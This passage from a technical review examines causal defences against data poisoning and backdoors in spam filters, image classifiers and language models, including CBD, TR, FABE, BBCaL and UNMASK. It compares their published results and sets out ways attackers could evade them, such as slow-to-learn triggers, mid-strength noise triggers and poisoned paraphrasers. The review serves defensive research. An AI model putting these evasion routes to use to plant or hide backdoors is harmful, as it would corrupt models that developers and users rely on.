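Reddy and colleagues favor the second explanation. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If the data doesn't record the policy, other features can partly stand in for it, even if they have no causal relation to the label. Using such features is reasonable with ordinary data but risky with poisoned data. W also stands in for an unrecorded confounder, the email's origin, which stops being informative once the attacker puts W into spam.

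A third reply is that most benchmarks can't reveal the harm. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that in most of the leading datasets it examines, models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate elsewhere. This suggests that the spurious correlations in those datasets never change in a harmful way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that the same pattern can also result from averaging over very different test examples. Similarly, a model can be accurate on clean test data and still contain a backdoor.

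### An attacker picks the worst change

Machlanski and colleagues' simulation makes it possible to calculate how large a change has to be before causal features win. They generated the quantity to predict as

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is the strength of their association with y. (The formula treats r as if it affected y, so it is best read as a model of any association that can change.) During training, s is 1.

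Let v be the variance of b·r, let the noise have variance 1, and suppose x and r are independent with mean zero. With plenty of training data, the average squared error at a new value of s is s²v + 1 for a model that uses only x, and (1 − s)²v + 1 for a model that uses all the features. The causal model therefore has the lower error only when s is below ½, which means the association has lost more than half its strength.

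The full model's error is 3v higher than the causal model's if the association reverses completely, to s = −1, and v lower if nothing changes. A developer who expected one of these two outcomes would do better on average with all the features unless reversals happened more than a quarter of the time. Using all the features may be reasonable when the new domain is another state or school, but an attacker can cause the reversal on purpose by putting W into spam.

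*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a spurious correlation almost completely reversed. The label depended on an object's shape, while its color agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in testing. Accuracy fell to 14% for an ordinary model but stayed near 85% for a model that used only shape.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version for an adversary who chooses the test data. It assumes that the label depends on some set of features in the same way everywhere, and that the adversary can change everything else. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error then uses only those invariant features. Intuitively, the adversary can always make the other features uninformative, which causes extra errors in a model that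 relies on them.

The theorem guarantees only that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error than this one, which may still be inaccurate. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also stress that nobody can check from the training data whether the invariance will hold in the test data. They start from a set of features that is invariant, but a poisoner may have corrupted the data the developer uses to find that set.

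Labelled examples from the new domain would help a developer choose between a cautious model and an accurate one. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) describe a model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. One symptom's relation to the disease changes between populations with different skin tones, but the other symptom may remain useful. For linear regression, they prove that the number of new examples needed to pick the better set of features scales inversely with the difference in error. A large difference therefore takes fewer examples to detect, but a developer usually has no labelled examples of a backdoor attack before it happens.

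*Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge*, by Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, describes a contest that came closer to an attack. Each of its four tasks had two test sets in which an outside agent had manipulated some of the variables. But the training data was unmanipulated, so the contest didn't test poisoning.

### Choosing features by what they cost the attacker

A defender could instead choose features by how hard they are for an attacker to add or drop. The worms described earlier are the clearest case, because a worm can't infect anything without the bytes its exploit needs. Those bytes must also be rare in harmless traffic to be useful for detection, since a worm that attacks a web server may need the same opening words as any ordinary request.

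In a spam filter, evidence of spam should be hard for a spammer to remove, and evidence of legitimate mail should be hard to add. W fails this test because a spammer can easily add a word. "Prize" is only slightly better, since a scammer can write "award" instead. A link or phone number is harder to remove, because many scammers need one so that the victim can respond.

A change is worthwhile for the attacker if

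(p₁ − p₀)·v > c,

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of getting past the filter before and after the change, v is now the value of a delivered message, and c is the cost of the change per message. Suppose a delivered message earns 0.1 cents and a reputable web domain raises its chances from 20% to 60%, a gain of 0.04 cents. If the domain costs $10 and lasts for 100,000 messages, it costs 0.01 cents per message and is worth buying. If the mail provider blocks it after 10,000, it costs 0.1 cents per message and isn't.

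For worms, keeping the features that are hard for an attacker to drop or forge agrees with the causal rule, because the attacker can't drop the bytes that cause the infection. For spam, the two rules can disagree. A scam's payment link is an effect of the sender's purpose, so a rule that keeps only direct causes discards it, even though the scammer needs it. Whether the recipient knows the sender is plausibly a cause of the label, so the causal rule keeps it. But the data may record only the address shown in the email, which the attacker-based rule would discard if the mail system doesn't verify it, because it is then easy to forge.

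The cost rule has a clear advantage against poisoning because its costs don't come from the training data. It excludes W no matter how many emails the attacker sends, how they are spread across sources, or whether their labels are correct.

Causal feature selection doesn't protect the weights of the features it keeps. Suppose payment links occur in 400 of 5,000 spam emails and 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones, which makes them 20 times as common in spam. If an attacker adds 380 emails that contain links and are labeled "legitimate", the ratio falls to about 1.1. The filter then gives almost no weight to payment links, even though the attacker's spam has to include them.

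The cost rule is also weak against attacks that exploit what other people write. An attacker can't easily remove a film's title from strangers' reviews, so the rule would classify the title as a safe feature, even though poisoned training data can make the model treat any review that mentions it as favorable. A causal rule could reject the title because naming a film doesn't make a review favorable.

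## Have causal methods stopped poisoning in neural networks?

The selection rules discussed so far need a list of features, such as the words in an email, that a developer can remove individually. A neural network receives pixels or raw text and learns its own features during training. It converts each input into a representation, typically a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, which its last layer uses to assign a label. The trigger may not correspond to any single number, so the developer may have no single feature to remove.

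Researchers have therefore adapted causal ideas to change how networks learn, or to alter inputs and see how the predictions change. Some of the resulting defences have cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to a few percent. However, the best-known one depends mainly on triggers being easy to learn, and its causal graph does little more than motivate the method.

### Two causal questions

A feature can affect a model's prediction without affecting the true label. A white square in the corner of a frog image can cause a backdoored classifier to predict "ship", but the image still shows a frog. A model may also fail to use features that are relevant to the true label, such as a frog's legs, if it has learned to rely on green backgrounds instead.

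A developer can test whether a feature affects the prediction by changing only that feature and running the model again. But the model's behavior can't show whether the feature bears on the true label, because the model learned from data that the attacker altered. To determine that, the developer needs data from a source the attacker didn't reach, or outside knowledge, such as the fact that adding a white square to an image doesn't make it a picture of a ship.

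In causal inference, a back-door path is a non-causal connection between two variables, typically through a common cause. "Backdoor adjustment", whose name is unrelated to backdoor attacks, is a formula that removes the path's influence.

### Training a network to differ from a poisoned one

The best-known causal defence comes from *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its causal graph has three variables: the image X, its label Y and the attack B. The image affects the label because annotators label what they see. The attack adds a trigger to the image and changes the label to the target. Because B affects both X and Y, it is a confounder, like the origin of the emails in the spam example.

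If B were known for every image, backdoor adjustment would give

P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X, B = 0)·P(B = 0) + P(Y | X, B = 1)·P(B = 1),

where do(X) means that someone sets the image instead of merely observing it. Suppose the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, and take a picture of a frog with the trigger. Under attack its label is always "ship". Without an attack, annotators would call it a frog. The adjusted probability of "ship" is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so "frog" wins. But a developer who knew which images were poisoned could simply delete them. Zhang and colleagues point out that B is hard to detect or measure, and they don't use the formula.

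Their method, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), trains two networks on the same poisoned data:

1. Train an early network for only about five passes through the data, then freeze it. By this point it has learned the poisoned images almost perfectly but is still making many mistakes on clean ones.
2. Train a final network for 100 passes, giving less weight to images that the early network has already learned.
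3. During this training, penalize the final network when its representation shares information with the early network's.
4. Discard the early network and use the final one.

The weight of an image in the second step is

w = early network's loss / (early network's loss + final network's loss),

where each loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the training label. Suppose the early network gives a poisoned image's label a probability of 99%, and the final network gives it 10%. The losses are 0.01 and 2.30, so the weight is about 0.004. For a difficult clean image, the probabilities might be 20% and 50%. The losses are then 1.61 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.70, about 160 times as high.

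The penalty in the third step uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. Zhang and colleagues estimate it with a small third network, which takes one representation from each of the two main networks and predicts whether both came from the same image. The final network is trained to make this prediction impossible.

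Complete independence would be undesirable, though, because if both representations help to distinguish frogs from ships, each contains information about the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the early network may capture some genuine relations, and that the penalty can make the final network lose useful information.

### Results, and a less favorable retest

Zhang and colleagues tested CBD on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 12-class subset of ImageNet, with 10% of the training data poisoned. They used six attacks on the first two datasets and four on the third. Average attack success fell from more than 99% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, 1.8% on traffic signs and 0.9% on the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 87.0%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on unpoisoned data without a defence. Training took 11% to 17% longer than usual.

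The defence also worked at other poisoning rates. When half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, it cut the success rate of four attacks from 100% to between 1.5% and 8.8%.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results when they ran CBD on CIFAR-10 with a different network.

| Attack | Trigger | Success without defence (Zhang and colleagues) | Success against CBD (Zhang and colleagues) | Success against CBD (Zhu and colleagues) |
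|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 100% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Trojan | Small patch | 100% | 1.2% | not tested |
| Blend | Faint overlay | 100% | 2.0% | 15.3% |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern, correct labels | 99.3% | 0.3% | 16.7% |
| Dynamic | Different for each image | 100% | 0.9% | 33.8% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 98.6% | 4.2% | 79.7% |

Zhu and colleagues also tried five other attacks, one of which succeeded 96.6% of the time. The average success rate across all ten attacks was 34.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.7%, about 10 points lower than without a defence.

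Zhu and colleagues may have put less effort into tuning CBD because they were comparing it with their own defence. The choice of network doesn't seem enough to explain the different results, since Zhang and colleagues had also tested CBD on a larger network and a transformer, and none of four attacks succeeded more than 3.8% of the time. Still, the retest shows that CBD's results depend heavily on details of the set-up.

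### CBD relies on triggers being easy to learn

CBD's training procedure suppresses whatever the early network learns in its first few passes, without checking whether those features have a causal relation to the label. A trigger that takes longer to learn should survive, and a genuine feature that is easy to learn may be suppressed along with the trigger.

The failures fit this explanation. WaNet was the most successful attack in the original CIFAR-10 test and among the most successful in the retest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that WaNet's warping is harder for the early network to learn than a patch, so the final network separates the trigger from the genuine features less well. They offer a similar explanation for SIG, the correct-label attack, which succeeded 5.4% of the time on traffic signs.

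Giving extra weight to images that a briefly trained model gets wrong can strengthen a backdoor, as it did in the blond hair experiment by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues. The same could happen with CBD. If the early network gives a poisoned image's label a probability of 1% and the final network gives it 10%, the image's weight is 0.67 instead of 0.004.

Zhang and colleagues tested CBD against an attacker who tries to slow down learning by adding faint noise to the poisoned images. The noise is chosen to keep a substitute network from learning the images quickly. Four attacks with this noise succeeded more than 97% of the time without a defence, but only 2.6% to 5.2% of the time against CBD, probably because the noise was tailored to the substitute network and lost its effect when another network started training from scratch. The test therefore shows that this way of slowing a trigger down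 doesn't work well, but it provides little evidence about triggers that really are slow to learn. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CBD becomes ineffective if the early network fails to capture the trigger.

### A decoy for the trigger

Zhu and colleagues' own defence, Trapping and Removing (TR), explicitly relies on simple patterns being easy to learn and uses no causal graph. Before training, the developer adds a small branch that runs from the input to the last layer, alongside the main network. This branch tends to learn the simple patterns, and the developer removes it after training.

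To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the training-loss gradient at the output of each branch. The gradients were equal at the start. Within six passes through the data, the gradient from poisoned images was more than 20 times as large at the shortcut as at the main network for a simple patch, and more than 1,000 times as large for two correct-label attacks. For clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

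This head start doesn't last, because the main network eventually learns the trigger too. With the shortcut alone, five attacks still succeeded 90.8% of the time on average. TR therefore adds penalties that push the two branches toward different representations and predictions. It also keeps the shortcut close to what it learned earlier and steers the main network away from that. With all the penalties, the average success rate fell to 0.5%.

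The penalties could also leave some genuine features learned only by the shortcut. To prevent this, TR weights each branch's share of the final prediction in proportion to its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the shortcut assigns 99% probability to one label and 1% to another, its entropy is 0.056. If the main network is split 60 to 40, its entropy is 0.673, and its share is 0.673/(0.673 + 0.056), or 92%. The main network then has to learn to classify the image even when the shortcut already predicts the right label. For a poisoned image, the penalties stop the main network from adopting the shortcut's prediction.

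TR averaged 0.4% in the same test of ten attacks in which CBD averaged 34.7%. Its clean accuracy was 93.4%, only about a point below the undefended network's. In a separate comparison by class, accuracy fell most for the target class, from 90.8% to 84.4%, and by no more than 3 points for any other class.

TR also withstood three attacks designed to defeat it, which succeeded 0%, 0.01% and 1.9% of the time. As with CBD, this is probably because the attackers had optimized their triggers on another network, so it isn't clear whether TR would stop a trigger that is inherently hard to learn.

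The size of the shortcut strongly affects how often complicated triggers succeed. WaNet succeeded 1.3% of the time against a shortcut with two blocks of layers, but 81.7% against one with a single block and 80.4% against one with three. Zhu and colleagues provide a rule for choosing the size from the structure of the main network and suggest adjusting it for new attacks, which a developer can't do without knowing about the attack.

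TR's results suggest that a defence can exploit how easily a network learns the planted correlation, without using any causal theory. They also show that a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee correct classification. In one example, the shortcut gave a poisoned image the target label, as intended, but the main network confidently predicted a third label that was also wrong. This counts as a failed attack even though the image was still misclassified.

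### Giving the network a sign of the attack

*Mind Control through Causal Inference* describes a defence that uses the causal graph more directly and aims to recover the correct labels of attacked images. During training, the network receives each image with a signal indicating whether someone has tampered with it. This signal is based on the image's frequency spectrum, which describes how much coarse and fine detail the image contains. The network can learn one relation between images and labels for tampered images and another for clean ones. After training, the developer supplies a fake "no attack" signal with every input, so the network treats all images as clean.

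In the notation of the causal graph, this means using P(Y | X, B = 0) for every image. The causal reasoning is useful here because it explains why the network needs the indicator during training and why the developer should then hold it fixed. The method doesn't depend on the trigger being easier to learn than everything else.

But the indicator has to reveal the attack. A checkerboard pattern should stand out in the frequency spectrum because it consists entirely of fine detail, while a naturally photographed hat might not. If tampered and clean images gave the same signal, the network couldn't separate the two relations, and the false "no attack" signal would change nothing.

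None of the clean training images contains the trigger, so they also don't show the network what label a triggered image would have without an attack. The network has to generalize from clean images and ignore a pattern it has seen only in attacked ones.

### Front-door adjustment in language models

Another formula from causal inference, front-door adjustment, can remove the influence of a confounder that nobody has recorded. It needs a third variable, M, that carries the entire effect of X on Y. The confounder must not influence M except through X. If smoking caused cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, for example, and nothing else affected both smoking and tar, tar could play this role even if an unrecorded gene made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The formula is

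P(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P(m | X) · Σₓ′ P(Y | m, x′) · P(x′).

The inner sum is the effect of M on Y, averaged over the values x′ that X takes in the data. The outer sum averages that effect over the values of M that X produces.

*Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to text in a defence called FABE (Front-door Adjustment for Backdoor Elimination). X is the original text, and M is a paraphrase written by a separate language model fine-tuned for the task.

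A simplified version of the film review attack shows what the formula does. Suppose 10% of the training reviews contain the trigger "mb", and the target label is "positive". The poisoned classifier alone would give a negative review containing "mb" a 95% chance of being positive. Given this review, the rewriting model returns a negative text 90% of the time and mistakenly returns a positive one the other 10%. Suppose the probability of "positive" is as follows.

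| | Original contains "mb" (10%) | Original lacks "mb" (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative rewritten text | 95% | 5% | 14% |
| Positive rewritten text | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The adjusted probability is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 22%, so the classifier correctly labels the review negative. The trigger in this review can now affect the result only by influencing the rewriting.

In experiments with words, sentences and grammatical patterns as triggers, FABE lowered the average attack success rate from 93.6% to 15.1%, compared with 66.6% for the best rival defence. The 15.1% doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor survived, because even an unpoisoned model can give the target label to many rewritten texts, as the z-score experiments showed.

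FABE's causal assumptions seem to matter more than CBD's. FABE doesn't rely on the trigger being easy to learn, and when Liu and colleagues altered parts of the defence, they found that satisfying the front-door conditions was important. But other researchers have weakened backdoors by paraphrasing texts without a causal formula, so part of FABE's benefit probably comes from the rewriting itself.

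The defense's main weakness is that it assumes the trigger is separate from the meaning. A good paraphrase can leave out "mb" because it means nothing, but in the attack by Wallace and colleagues, the trigger was the title of a James Bond film, and a faithful paraphrase of a review has to name the film. An attacker who could poison the rewriting model would also violate the front-door conditions, because the attack would influence M directly.

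Rewriting every input also takes a lot of computation. *Enhancing Front-door Defense with Causal Effect Maximization in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier method's shortcomings to heavy computation and a poor way of choosing among candidate texts. For its own defence, it reports attack success rates 6.4% lower on average than those of existing causal defences, with comparable clean accuracy.

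### Adding noise to see whether the prediction changes

Developers often use a model that someone else trained, and may see only the labels it returns. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *BBCaL*, designed a detector for this situation. It makes seven copies of an incoming image, each with more random noise than the last, to serve as counterfactual versions. It then records the noise level at which the predicted label first changes.

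The model's predicted label for a clean image usually changes at a moderate level of noise. A trigger that is the same for every image, such as a patch, tends to preserve the target label even when noise obscures the rest of the picture. A little noise tends to break a trigger tailored to each image, which changes the label. BBCaL therefore flags images whose labels change at unusually low or high noise levels.

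Hu and colleagues tested nine attacks on each of three datasets. They measured the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.91 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on traffic signs and 0.84 on a subset of ImageNet. The lowest score for any attack was 0.73.

A detector with those scores can still raise many false alarms. On CIFAR-10, BBCaL caught 95% of attacked images on average, and 80% of the images it flagged were attacked. If half of the test images carried a trigger, as the other detectors' results suggest, BBCaL must have flagged about 24% of the clean images. At that rate, if only 1% of incoming images carried a trigger, about 96% of its alarms would be false.

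BBCaL runs a causal experiment, since it changes the input and observes the effect on the prediction. But noise changes the whole image, so the experiment measures only how well the prediction withstands noise, not which feature was responsible for it. An unusually clear photograph of a ship might also keep its label through a lot of added noise, even though the prediction should depend on the ship.

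The method assumes that triggers are either much more or much less resistant to noise than ordinary image content. It doesn't directly assume that they were easy to learn. The causal graph alone doesn't imply this difference in noise resistance. An attacker could look for a trigger of intermediate strength that loses its effect at about the same noise level as the content of a typical clean image.

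### Testing named shortcuts in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, take a more precise approach, and handle the two causal questions separately. Their method searches a text dataset for possible shortcuts and then tests whether a trained classifier uses them:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each one as a short piece of code, such as a check for the word "never".
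2. Statistical tests keep only patterns that are associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in another part held back for confirmation.
3. Among examples that contain a pattern but have a different label, the method checks whether the classifier still predicts the associated label too often.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. If the probability of the associated label drops significantly, the classifier was using the pattern.

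The last step matters because a model doesn't necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MultiNLI, the sentence inference dataset from the first section. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa on only six. In sentiment data, the method found correlations but none that the classifier relied on.

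The method can also help correct a model. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to build balanced groups of examples, then adjusted the classifiers using those groups. Accuracy rose by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test designed to expose shortcuts in sentence inference.

Of the methods in this section, UNMASK comes closest to selecting features by their causal role, and it doesn't depend on how quickly a model learns them. The edits show whether a pattern affects the prediction. The language models judge whether the pattern is irrelevant to the true label, using knowledge from outside the dataset. If they judge correctly, this offers a way around the argument that nobody can distinguish planted from natural features using the data alone.

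However, Ravuru and Srivastava evaluated UNMASK on ordinary datasets and didn't plant any triggers. UNMASK would probably need changes to find triggers. Its third step needs examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and a typical backdoor provides none, because every training example with "mb" has the target label. A developer could create such examples by inserting the suspected trigger into clean ones.

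A rare trigger might not even reach that step, because the search for patterns uses a sample of 5,000 training examples. If an attacker planted 50 poisoned reviews among 67,439, as in the direct version of the James Bond attack, the sample would contain about four of them on average. The language model would have to detect a pattern in those four examples, which might be spread over different batches.

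The same kind of experiment would be useful when the trigger is ordinary image content. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks that change only the labels of images with an unusual characteristic, for instance by labeling green cars as frogs. The attacker doesn't need to alter any images, even after training, and existing defenses were ineffective. The paper proposes a causality-based method for detecting and repairing such backdoors. In principle, a developer could digitally repaint a green car red and see whether the prediction changes from "frog" to "car", but would first have to suspect that the color was the trigger.

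### Other triggers may work after a repair

Most of these experiments measure success with the attacker's original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a model can stop responding to that trigger and still be vulnerable to others. They first average a backdoored network's representations of clean images and, separately, of the same images with the trigger. They call the difference between the two averages the backdoor direction.

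Shifting the representations of 100 clean images along this direction, without changing the images themselves, raised the average probability of the target label. It rose from about 7% with no shift to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. Because the experiment changed the network's internal representations directly, it shows that the direction has a causal effect on the prediction.

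Abad and colleagues then took CIFAR-10 networks that they had repaired with one of two published methods and searched for small changes to each image that would push its representation in this direction and produce the target label. After the repair, the original triggers worked only 8% to 21% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The new changes, which they call alternative triggers, worked 63% to 87% of the time.

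It isn't clear how much of this is due to the backdoor, because evasion attacks can often fool an unpoisoned network with small changes too. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers don't work on clean networks, but they don't report results for their new search on clean networks. That comparison matters because, in the TrojAI program, patches found by a similar kind of search worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models.

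Abad and colleagues argue that their changes to images exploit the backdoor because these changes move representations in the backdoor direction. This is weak evidence, because their search rewards movement in that direction. A standard search without the reward also reached the target label for 98% of images on a backdoored CIFAR-10 network. The alternative triggers are also less convenient than the original ones, since the attacker needs access to the model to calculate a new change for every image.

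All the repairs in these experiments came after the network had learned the backdoor. CBD and TR try to keep the final network from learning it, and Abad and colleagues tested neither. A fair test would run the same search on a network trained with one of these defences and on one trained on unpoisoned data, and compare how often each gives the target label.
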